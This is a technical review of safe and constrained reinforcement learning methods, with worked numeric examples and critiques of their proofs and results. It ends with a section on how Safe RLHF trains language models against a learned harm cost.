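Suppose the robot discovers an alley where it earns 9 and fails with probability 0.03. If it fails on one of its first three trips there, which happens about 8 per cent of the time, the critic estimates the alley's risk at 0.33. The alley then appears both less rewarding and riskier than the shortcut, so it doesn't look like the best route at any λ. The robot could average 9.12 within the limit by taking the alley on 88 per cent of trips and the shortcut on the rest, but without the alley it can average at most 6.67. Measuring the cost doesn't reveal the mistake, because the robot's failure rate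 is exactly at the limit of 0.05 and λ therefore doesn't change.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in a grid world called GuardedMaze. A short path to the goal passes a place where a guard sometimes appears, and a long path avoids that place. An agent that considers only the average cost takes the short path. An agent that gives more weight to bad outcomes should take the long one, but it can take neither if the guard is rare enough. According to the paper, the agent overestimates the cost of the long path and explores too cautiously to correct that estimate.

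SQRL's poor cube rotation may have had a similar cause. The failure rate is low in such cases, so a designer who monitors only safety won't notice the problem.

### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, decided that too much caution was the better error. Their method, CSC, learns from a failure flag that ends the episode, and limits the probability of failure per episode to χ. It trains the critic to overestimate risk by reversing conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of data. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated reward of actions the data don't support. CSC raises their estimated risk, by minimising

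α (E_data[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C]) + ½ E_data[(Q_C − y)²].

The first part raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The weight α sets how strongly it does this. The second part is the usual squared error between the critic's estimate and its target y.

If the critic can fit every action separately, the best estimate for an action is

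y + α (π/β − 1),

where π is how often the current policy takes the action in that state and β is how often the data contain it. Suppose α is 0.1, the robot now takes the shortcut on half its trips, and 40 per cent of the stored trips used it. The critic then puts the shortcut's risk at 0.225, which is too high, and the detour's at 0.003, which is too low. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimates are too high by only 0.004. So the critic isn't pessimistic about every action. It is pessimistic about actions the policy has begun to take more often, and if the policy hasn't changed since it collected the data, there is no pessimism at all.

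CSC uses the critic in two places. The policy update subtracts λ times the estimated cost advantage, and also limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. The λ update combines the measured failure rate of the last batch of episodes with the critic's estimate of how the new policy will change it. While the agent acts, CSC also rejects risky actions, much as SQRL does, using the threshold

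ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the last batch).

It draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none passes.

The threshold is very strict. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.05 and a measured failure rate of 0.03, it is 0.0002. If the policy fails in 3 per cent of episodes, an accurate critic would put the risk of most of its actions well above that. If the failure rate in the last batch exceeded the limit, the threshold is negative, so an accurate critic would reject every action. Many actions may therefore have come from the rule of taking the lowest estimate. This rule favours caution, but the lowest of 100 noisy estimates may also be the least accurate.

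Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated environments. In two, a point or a small car had to cross a maze with traps. The agent started with 25 units of health, lost one for every step in a trap, and failed when its health reached zero. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block to a goal, without toppling it in one and without pushing it out of a rectangle in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot called Laikago had to walk as fast as possible without falling. Because walking was so difficult, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

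The experiments compared CSC with ordinary policy optimisation, the same method with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, a constrained method called CPO, and a safety critic made of 20 networks. CSC reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, and its rewards were similar or better. CPO and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures eventually, so CSC's main advantage was reaching that level sooner. Each result is an average of only four runs.

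A stricter χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times, mostly early on, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues expected this, since an agent that learns only from failures can't avoid them all, however pessimistic its critic. In the car environment, starting with 1,000 stored steps that people had labeled as safe or unsafe reduced the failures significantly. Surprisingly, changing α, the setting that controls how pessimistic the critic is, from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference. Anyone who can easily collect labeled steps should probably do so before adjusting α.

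### Testing the bound

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, each new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ is the limit on how far the policy may move in one update. The term ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from choosing a single action with the new policy instead of the old policy.

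The experiments use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Even if ε_C is only 0.01, the last term is about 14, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the one used, and the policy would hardly change with each update.

The third term can offset the last one if the critic overestimates enough. With ε_C = 0.01, the average overestimate would have to be about 0.14, nearly three times a limit of 0.05. But nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, so the proof uses its largest possible value, 2, which raises the required overestimate to more than 28. CSC caps the critic's estimates at 1, and a cost advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so the overestimate can't exceed 2 and the condition can't be met with CSC's settings.

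The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true early in training, when most failures happen.

According to a second theorem, about the reward, the safety constraint only mildly slows convergence. The theorem relies on the statement that λ strictly decreases during training, which keeps the sum of its values bounded. But a multiplier has to rise when the cost exceeds the limit. For the robot with two routes, λ either rises or falls to 22.2 and then has to stay there, so the sum grows with every update. The theorem's extra error term is proportional to the average λ, so it doesn't shrink with more training. It vanishes only if λ falls to zero, which happens when the limit no longer restricts the policy.

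The λ update in CSC's appendix also appears to have the wrong sign, since it lowers λ when the estimated cost is above the limit. This may be a misprint. Stricter limits did lead to fewer failures in the experiments, but rejecting risky actions could have produced that result without λ. The theorems therefore add little to the experimental evidence for CSC.

### Ensembles and upper confidence bounds

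CSC raises the estimates for actions the policy has started to favour, whether or not the critic is unsure about them. Wu and colleagues try to measure the uncertainty instead. Their method, the conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. It then replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound,

average of the critics + k × standard deviation of the critics.

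Suppose four critics estimate the shortcut's risk as 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22. Their average is 0.16 and their standard deviation is 0.045. The bound is 0.18 with k = 0.5, still below the true 0.20, and 0.25 with k = 2. The designer can't know in advance which k gives the right answer.

CAL uses the bound both to train the policy and to update λ, so the bound needs to be close to the true cost. If it is too high, the limit is in effect stricter than the designer intended. Wu and colleagues expect this overestimate to shrink during training. CAL adds the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, which steadies the policy. The policy then collects more data about the same few behaviours, so the critics begin to agree and the margin shrinks. In their two example tasks, the disagreement fell towards zero and the bound approached the true cost.

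On one of those tasks, PointButton2, where a robot has to press buttons among moving obstacles, the bound didn't overestimate the cost at the start of training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the robot incurs a cost there. If none of the critics has learned from enough failures, their estimates can all be near zero, which makes the margin small when it should be large. COP-Q's critics had the same problem with a rare failure flag.

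The margin still mattered a lot. With k = 0, the policy violated the limit far more often, and on two navigation tasks it never learned to meet it. If k was too large, the reward suffered. Without the squared penalty, the results oscillated severely. The number of critics made less difference, except on a harder task where more critics helped. These settings worked in their experiments:

| Setting | Value |
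|---|---|
| Margin k | 0.5, or 0.8 on one pushing task |
| Number of cost critics | 4 for running robots, 6 for navigation |
| Squared penalty strength | 10 on most tasks, 100 or 1,000 on three running tasks |
| Updates per step in the environment | 20 on most tasks, 10 or 40 on two |

When data were limited, CAL earned more reward than three other off-policy methods, with fewer violations during training. It also matched the rewards of on-policy methods that used 5 million steps, in far fewer steps. Part of this efficiency comes from CAL's 20 updates per step, which is more than the other off-policy methods normally made. When Wu and colleagues gave those methods more updates on two tasks, the methods earned more reward but still didn't meet the cost limits. One would expect this if the extra updates made the policy better at exploiting a critic that underestimates cost.

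They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bid for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad update would do harm for a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3 per cent of cases, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 per cent for four other methods, but it was still far from meeting the constraint. CAL also brought in the highest payments, though the size of the gain is unclear because the published figures are normalised and put one method at exactly 0 in the third week.

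*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Li et al.) describes another way to make the critic pessimistic, which is to store unsafe states and add an extra cost around them. Unlike an ensemble, this method doesn't depend on disagreement between critics, but it can only flag dangers that resemble those the agent has already met.

### Starting with a looser limit

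All these methods risk making the agent avoid safe actions. One remedy is to allow more failures at first, while the critic has the most to learn, and tighten the limit later. Bharadhwaj and colleagues analyse a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training rounds, and argue that the total number of failures then grows only with the square root of the amount of data.

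If the limit is 0.5/√t and each round is one episode, it reaches 0.05 after 100 episodes. Over those episodes it allows about 9 failures, compared with 5 under a fixed limit of 0.05. Over 10,000 episodes it allows about 99, compared with 500 under the fixed limit. But the limit keeps shrinking, and after 625 episodes it falls below 0.02, the risk of the detour. It is then impossible to meet, and λ rises without end. A practical schedule should stop at the limit the designer wants, as the ADRC method's moving target does.

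The argument for the square-root rate depends on the earlier bound, so it has the same problems. A loose start also works only if the agent uses it to try the actions it would later avoid. The robot might have all its early failures on the shortcut and never go near the alley.

### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

Zhang and Guo do without λ and multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the expected total cost of the episode:

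weight = b^d / (b^d − 1) × (1 − b^(C − d)).

C is the cost so far plus the critic's estimate of future cost, d is the limit, and b is a constant above 1. The weight falls from 1 when C is 0 to 0 when C equals d, and is negative above d. With b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is 0.996 at a cost of 20 and 0.67 at 24, but −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. An overestimate therefore has little effect while the expected cost is well below the limit, whereas an ordinary penalty grows with every unit of estimated cost.

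They also clip the critic's estimate of future cost at d, which limits the damage from a single wild estimate. If the critic wrongly predicts a cost of 60 at the start of an episode, the weight is 0, so the agent gets no reward for the action and no penalty. Because there is no multiplier, nothing accumulates while the critic is wrong.

The method doesn't remove over-caution near the limit. For the robot with two routes, b = 3 gives the detour a weight of 0.61. Clipping cuts the shortcut's estimated risk from 0.20 to 0.05, which is exactly the limit, so its weight is 0. The robot therefore always takes the detour and never uses the remaining 0.03 of its limit. If the critic puts the detour's risk at 0.06, clipping cuts that to 0.05 as well. Both routes have a weight of 0, so the weights no longer favor the safer one. The formula also assumes positive rewards. A reward of −1 with a weight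 of −2 becomes +2, which would reward the agent for breaking the limit. Zhang and Guo report that the method balances reward and safety better overall than several earlier methods.

### Optimistic exploration

A more direct remedy is to send the agent where the critic may be too pessimistic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes ORAC, which uses a separate policy to collect data. This policy prefers actions that might have a higher reward or a lower cost than the critics' average estimate, which leads it to try actions the critics are uncertain about. The agent's final policy remains cautious. In GuardedMaze, ORAC found the long path that the ordinary cautious agent had given up on.

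In the robot's case, several critics that had learned from only three trips through the alley would probably disagree about its risk. The most optimistic plausible estimate might be 0.05, so the robot would try the alley again, and a few more trips would bring the risk estimate down. But the same rule would send the robot to places that really are dangerous. According to Li and colleagues, ORAC doesn't limit the cost of collecting data.

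Their method, COX-Q, adds such a limit. It takes the action the current policy would choose and shifts it in a promising direction. If the expected cost is within the limit, the direction depends only on reward. If it is above the limit, the algorithm removes any part of the shift that would raise the optimistic cost estimate or lower the optimistic reward estimate.

COX-Q also shortens moves that would make the expected cost exceed the limit. If the limit is 10, the expected cost is 8 and the full move would add 5, the agent makes only 40 per cent of the move. The largest permitted move depends on recently measured costs, so the agent explores less when those costs are too high, even if the critic is wrong.

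COX-Q's critics predict a range of possible future costs instead of the average. COX-Q pools the predictions of all its critics, sorts them and discards the lowest few before computing a target, which counteracts underestimation. Costs and large rewards are rare on the navigation tasks, so discarding predictions can slow learning. For those tasks, Li and colleagues kept every prediction and trained the policy and λ on a pessimistic estimate instead.

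When simulated robots had to run under a speed limit, COX-Q kept the constraint cost during data collection near or below the limit, while each of the other off-policy methods incurred higher training costs on at least one task. On navigation, the bias of its critics settled near zero, while the other methods' critics were overcautious or unstable. The new exploration rule contributed little to the navigation result. A version without the rule did about as well, and raising reward conflicted with lowering cost in fewer than 10 per cent of early steps.

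Li and colleagues also trained agents to drive among other simulated cars, and tested each one over 2,000 episodes. They gave ORAC the same type of critics as COX-Q, to isolate the effect of exploration. Each cell gives collisions in the test, then test episodes in which the car ran out of time, then collisions and departures from the road during training:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
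|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 / 2 / 1,570 | 33 / 0 / 1,755 | 55 / 0 / 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 / 1,544 | 23 / 1 / 739 | 36 / 17 / 1,675 |
| ORAC | 97 / 887 / 3,215 | 18 / 12 / 3,589 | 28 / 86 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 / 1,665 | 12 / 0 / 1,123 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

ORAC's car ran out of time in 44 per cent of the overtaking episodes, so optimistic exploration doesn't reliably prevent over-caution. ORAC also had at least about twice as many accidents in training as COX-Q. In testing, COX-Q had about as few collisions as ORAC when overtaking and fewer in the other two scenarios, and it almost always finished in time. CAL had the fewest accidents in training, which may matter more if the training happens on a real road.

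These results come from a single training run per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also switched off the adjustment based on measured cost, because with such a strict limit it would have stopped exploration altogether. The limit was 0.01 and each accident added 10 to the cost, so roughly one accident was allowed per 1,000 episodes, but COX-Q's car had about 50 when overtaking. Li and colleagues blame the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

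They conclude from the navigation tasks that when costs are rare, underestimated cost is a bigger obstacle than poor exploration. They suggest replaying informative experiences more often when training the cost critic. This would help the critic learn more from the failures the agent has already had, but the robot would still have to drive through the alley again to learn that it is safe.

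## Limiting rare disasters and limiting every state

A robot that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 500 in the hundredth has an average cost of 5. It is well within a limit of 25, so dual ascent would lower λ. Other kinds of limit judge the same record differently:

| Limit | What must stay within bounds | Result for the 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average cost, at most 25 | 5, passes |
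| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, at most 25 | 50, fails |
| Probability | Share of episodes that cost more than 25, at most 5 per cent | 1 per cent, passes |
| Every state | Expected cost from each starting state, at most 25 | Depends on where the bad episode started |

A limit on the mean suits harms that add up, such as motor wear. CVaR suits harms that vary in size, such as collisions, where a few severe ones cause most of the damage. A probability limit suits harms that are about equally bad whenever they happen, because it ignores their size. The hundredth episode could have had a cost of 50,000 and the record would still meet the limit. A limit on every state suits harms that fall on particular people, because a limit on the mean would let safe trips elsewhere offset bad episodes that all happen on one street.

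The strictest limit requires the constraint to hold with probability 1. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough.

The mean is popular partly because it is easy to learn. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) points out that the ordinary Bellman equation works for it. CVaR also adds nothing if each episode costs either 0 or 1, because the average of the worst half is then twice the failure probability, provided that probability is at most one half. For the robot with two routes, a limit of 0.05 on the worst half means failing in at most 2.5 per cent of episodes, so it could take the shortcut on one trip in 36. The designer could get the same result by halving d.

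### A critic that predicts the spread of future cost

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves or stays still at each of two steps. Each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but it exceeds the limit in 81 per cent of episodes.

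Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, is SAC-Lagrangian with a different safety critic. One network predicts the average future cost Q_C, as before, and a second predicts its variance V. The equation for the variance simplifies to

V(s, a) = γ² (E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_C(s′, a′)]).

The uncertainty now is the uncertainty that will remain after the next step, plus the uncertainty about which state and action come next. WCSAC then assumes that future cost follows a bell curve, which gives the average of the worst share α directly:

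CVaR = Q_C + k √V.

The factor k is 0.20 for the worst 90 per cent of outcomes, 0.80 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already computed CVaR this way for returns. WCSAC replaces the estimated cost with CVaR throughout SAC-Lagrangian. The policy maximises the reward critic minus λ times CVaR, and λ rises when CVaR is above the limit. With α = 1, k is 0 and the method is ordinary SAC-Lagrangian.

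The bell curve fits rare disasters badly. The 100 episodes at the start of this section have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 50:

| Share of episodes | True average cost | Bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 90 per cent | 5.6 | 14.7 |
| Worst 10 per cent | 50 | 92 |
| Worst 1 per cent | 500 | 138 |

The estimate is too cautious for moderate values of α and far too low for the very worst episodes.

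Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a task in which a simulated robot drives to a goal past a hazard. The limit was 15, and each method had three training runs with 100 test episodes each:

| Method | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90 per cent | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
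| WCSAC, worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on mean cost, but its worst episodes had two and a half times the cost of the worst episodes of the agent with no limit. About 99 per cent of its total cost came from the worst 30 of its 300 test episodes. Each version of WCSAC met its own limit, and the strictest one also kept the cost of its worst tenth of episodes below 15.

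The result for the worst 90 per cent is suspiciously good. The average over the worst 90 per cent can exceed the mean by at most 11 per cent, so limiting it should hardly differ from limiting the mean. The extra caution may come from the bell curve's overestimate or from chance, since there were only three runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared its method with this nearly risk-neutral version of WCSAC, so the comparison is weak evidence about rare disasters.

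### Dropping the bell curve

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), a later paper by the same group, replaced the bell curve with a quantile critic. This network takes a fraction τ and predicts the cost that an episode stays below with probability τ. For τ = 0.9, training penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equal overestimate. To get CVaR for the worst tenth of episodes, the algorithm averages the predictions for several values of τ between 0.9 and 1.

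They compared the two critics in a toy game where some players retire early, so total costs fall into two clusters. The policy met the limit at every α with the quantile critic, but only when α was about 0.7 or more with the bell-curve critic.

They also ran two navigation tasks with a limit of 25, using ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per method. Each cell gives return, average cost and the average cost of the worst half:

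| Critic and limit | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Bell curve, worst half | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantile, mean | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile, worst half | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic led to policies that met their limits, but those policies earned much less reward. On CarButton, an agent with no limit earned 21.4.

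With the bell-curve critic, λ soon settled at a small value even though the policy was unsafe. Yang and colleagues think the algorithm wrongly treated the policy as safe. The version that limits the mean also failed, and it doesn't use the variance, so part of the quantile critic's advantage must come from something other than how it models the tail, perhaps a better estimate of the average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence and can't ensure safety during training.

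An unknown cost makes tail limits much harder to use. Only ten of 1,000 labelled episodes belong to the worst 1 per cent, and the critic has to learn from those ten how bad a disaster is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* that SAC-Lagrangian trains less reliably when violations are rare. Labelling episodes only as safe or unsafe is also not enough, because the tail average depends on how far an episode exceeds the limit, so people would have to rate how bad the worst episodes were.

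### Critics that track the worst future state

Reachability critics predict the worst moment of an episode instead of its total cost. The critics in *FAITH* and *λ-Reachability* are of this kind. Let h(s) measure how far a state is beyond a safety boundary, with negative values inside it. If nothing is random and the agent acts as safely as possible, the critic should satisfy

V(s) = max(h(s), min over actions of V(s′)).

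The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst moment after the best next action. For the moving point in *FAITH*, h is the distance from the centre minus 1. At position 0.8 and speed 0.9, h is −0.2, but even with full braking the point stops at 1.205, so V is 0.205.

A positive V means that every action from that state leads to a violation, so raising λ there is useless and the agent can only learn to avoid entering such states. If the critic instead evaluates the current policy, a positive value may just mean that this policy brakes too late.

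Like the failure critic's equation, this one has too many solutions without a discount. For a robot that stands still at h = −1, any number from −1 upwards satisfies it. A standard remedy is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), min over actions of V(s′)),

which has only the correct solution, V = −1, in this case. But the discount again hides distant danger. Suppose a robot is 0.2 inside the boundary at every step until an unavoidable violation of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, V is negative if the violation is seven or more steps away, so the critic classifies the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, this happens from 69 steps.

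Averaging over random next states can also hide a rare danger. If the next state has a 1 per cent chance of V = 0.5 and a 99 per cent chance of V = −0.2, the average is −0.193, so a critic that uses this average would allow the risk at every step. Reachability critics therefore work better for systems with fairly predictable motion than for systems where chance can cause rare accidents.

They also need a margin, such as the tilt angle that Ha and colleagues measured on their walking robot. With such a margin, near misses are informative even if the robot never falls. If the only signal is a failure flag, h is either 0 or 1, and the worst future value shows only whether a failure will occur. The equation for a fixed policy then becomes the one for the failure critic, and the method loses its advantage. A cost model could supply the margin, but a large error at one step could determine the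 estimate for the whole episode, whereas in a sum that error would be only one term.

### A multiplier for every state

Suppose the robot with two routes serves six addresses equally often and takes the shortcut to only one of them. Its average failure rate is exactly 0.05, but deliveries to that address fail 20 per cent of the time. A limit of 0.05 for every address would rule out this policy.

An episode can also satisfy a limit on a sum while violating the constraint at individual steps. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe a controller that keeps the sum of a quantity below zero even though the quantity rises above zero at one step. They count only the excess, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones, and require the total excess to be zero. A single λ is then enough in theory.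 But measured excess is never negative, so the penalty can grow but never shrink, even if it has made the agent far too cautious.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a separate multiplier for each state. There are infinitely many states, so a neural network computes the multiplier λ(s) from the state s. According to *SafeRL-Kit*, the limit applies to every starting state from which some policy can meet it, and the network's final layer keeps λ(s) positive. Training raises λ(s) where the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it elsewhere. For the delivery robot, λ would rise for the one address with the shortcut and fall for the other five. If both routes to an address were too dangerous, λ would keep rising there, so *Feasible Actor-Critic* also uses the network to identify states where no policy can meet the limit.

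The paper acknowledges that training oscillates and is sensitive to how the network is updated. A single λ already lags behind the cost, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a network makes this worse. Raising λ near a hazard also raises it in neighbouring safe states, because they share the network's parameters. Once the policy avoids a hazard, new data no longer include it, so the network may lose the penalty it learned there and the policy may return.

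For example, suppose a hazardous state is 0.5 above the limit and a neighbouring state is 0.05 below it. With separate multipliers and a step size of 1, λ would rise by 0.5 in the first state and fall by 0.05 in the second. If the network also applies 80 per cent of each state's change to the other, λ rises by 0.46 in the first and 0.35 in the second, so the agent avoids the second state even though it was safe.

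### ALaM: a squared penalty and a regression target

Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, changes two things. It adds a squared penalty, so the weight on cost in each state becomes

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the excess of expected cost over the limit and ρ is the strength of the penalty. This is APPO's formula applied to each state separately.

The second change uses this same expression as a target for the multiplier network. The algorithm computes the target for a batch of states and trains the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Where the target is above zero, the first step of this regression moves in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent, so the benefit must come from later steps with the target held fixed. In the example, those steps would lower the neighbouring state's λ again, because it rose by 0.35 when it should have fallen.

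These are the main settings in SAC-ALaM, which combines the method with SAC:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy updates between multiplier updates | 200 |
| Regression steps per multiplier update | 5 |
| Learning rate of the multiplier network | 0.00001, a tenth of the other networks' rate |
| Growth of ρ when violations are too large | 1 per cent, up to a maximum of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training approaches in the limit is the best feasible one. The proof assumes that the networks fit their targets exactly, that return is a concave function of the policy and that cost is a convex one. Concavity means that averaging two policies' actions never gives a worse return than the average of their returns, which is false in many ordinary problems, such as when an agent can pass a wall on the left or the right. Zhang and colleagues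 say that the usual workaround, averaging occupancy measures, is hard to extend to a limit on every state.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, SAC-ALaM had the best average combination of return and cost, and its results varied less than those of the other methods. SAC-Lagrangian and the multiplier network of *Feasible Actor-Critic* both oscillated strongly. PID control and a version of APPO built on SAC reduced the oscillation but often had lower returns. On the button-pressing tasks, the other methods either far exceeded the cost limit or were too cautious. A version of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of regression oscillated more and performed worse, which supports the switch to regression.

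The learned multipliers also made physical sense. Around an obstacle, λ(s) rose with the robot's speed because a faster robot needs more room to brake. Inside the obstacle, λ(s) fell with speed because a faster robot leaves sooner. This decrease is reasonable when each step in a danger zone adds to the cost, but it would be wrong for a crash, which is worse at high speed.

The experimental results are average episode costs, which don't establish that every state was safe. Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the limit on discounted cost from 0 to 0.1 to avoid over-caution. With γ = 0.99, this limit permits an action that is certain to lead to one unsafe step 230 steps later.

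When the cost is unknown, limiting every state also makes the critic's errors harder to correct. Training can adjust a single λ using measured failures, which partly corrects for a poor critic. But an agent rarely visits the same state often enough to measure its failure rate, so λ(s) has to depend on the critic's estimate. If the labels contain no failures near a hazard, the critic may underestimate the cost there, and λ(s) will then stay too low near the hazard.

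### Sauté RL: putting the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL needs no multiplier. It gives the policy an extra input z, the part of the cost limit that the agent has not yet used in the episode. At the start z equals d, and after each step

z ← (z − c) / γ_c,

where c is the cost of the step and γ_c the discount factor for costs. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty at every step instead. The policy can therefore take risks while it has plenty of budget and become careful when little remains.

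The change affects only the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to several, including PPO and SAC. They can also train one policy for a range of limits by starting training episodes with different budgets.

An infinite penalty for exceeding the budget would make an optimal policy always stay within it, if that were possible, but a real algorithm needs a finite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. Any finite penalty gives only an approximation, and the designer again has to choose it by hand. For the robot with two routes, a single failure exceeds the budget of 0.05, and even the detour fails on 2 per cent of trips, so no policy can be certain of staying within budget. If the total penalty for exceeding the budget is N, the detour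 is worth 6 − 0.02N and the other route 10 − 0.20N, the same values as under the fixed penalty described at the beginning.

The method also stops discouraging further harm once the budget is gone. Every later step gets the same penalty whatever the agent does, so an episode that ends at a cost of 26 can score the same as one that ends at 500. And dividing the remaining budget by γ_c at each step makes it grow when it isn't used. With γ_c = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 68 after 100 harmless steps, which allows much more harm late in an episode than the original limit suggests.

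Like a policy that takes λ as an input, Sauté RL needs a cost signal even after training, because the policy uses z at every step. If people label episodes only after they end, z is not available in time. A cost model could estimate z, but its errors would accumulate. Predicted costs that never occurred would use up the budget and make the agent needlessly careful towards the end of the episode. If the model misses a rare kind of harm, z stays high and the policy continues to take risks as if the harm had not occurred.

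## Training language models with harm as a learned cost

Nobody can write down a formula for whether a text is harmful. The same instructions may be useful in a chemistry lesson and dangerous in reply to someone planning an attack. Training a language model to be helpful without being harmful is therefore the same problem as training a robot whose failures only people can recognise. Researchers fit a cost model to people's judgments and use a multiplier to weigh the estimated harm against helpfulness.

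In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward, while a KL penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the original model.

Here the language model is the policy, each word or piece of a word is an action, and a whole answer is an episode. The cost model scores only finished answers, so the safety critic has to predict that score from an incomplete answer.

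### Safe RLHF

As far as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) knew, their *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. They started from the language model Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

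Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 per cent). *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label, so a helpfulness model can't also serve as a cost model.

The cost model gives each answer a cost C, which should be positive if the answer is harmful. For a pair of answers with costs C₁ and C₂, of which the first is more harmful, training minimises

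−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term fits the comparison. The other two put the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, as PbCRL does for robots. σ(C) then estimates the probability that people would label the answer unsafe, which is 0.88 at a cost of 2 and 0.12 at −2. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less.

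Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Since this is hard to enforce, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to d, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They trained the language model with PPO-Lagrangian and updated the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost − d),

using a moving average of recent costs. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ slow to recover from low values. With a step size α of 0.04 and an average cost 2 units above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.08, but only from 0.1 to 0.1008. If a long run of harmless answers has brought λ down and harm then returns, the penalty may take a long time to catch up.

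In each of the three rounds, annotators labelled answers from the current model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model with new prompts, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that people judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. People also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. Each round added new prompts and labels as well as more training, so we can't tell from these gains how much the multiplier contributed.

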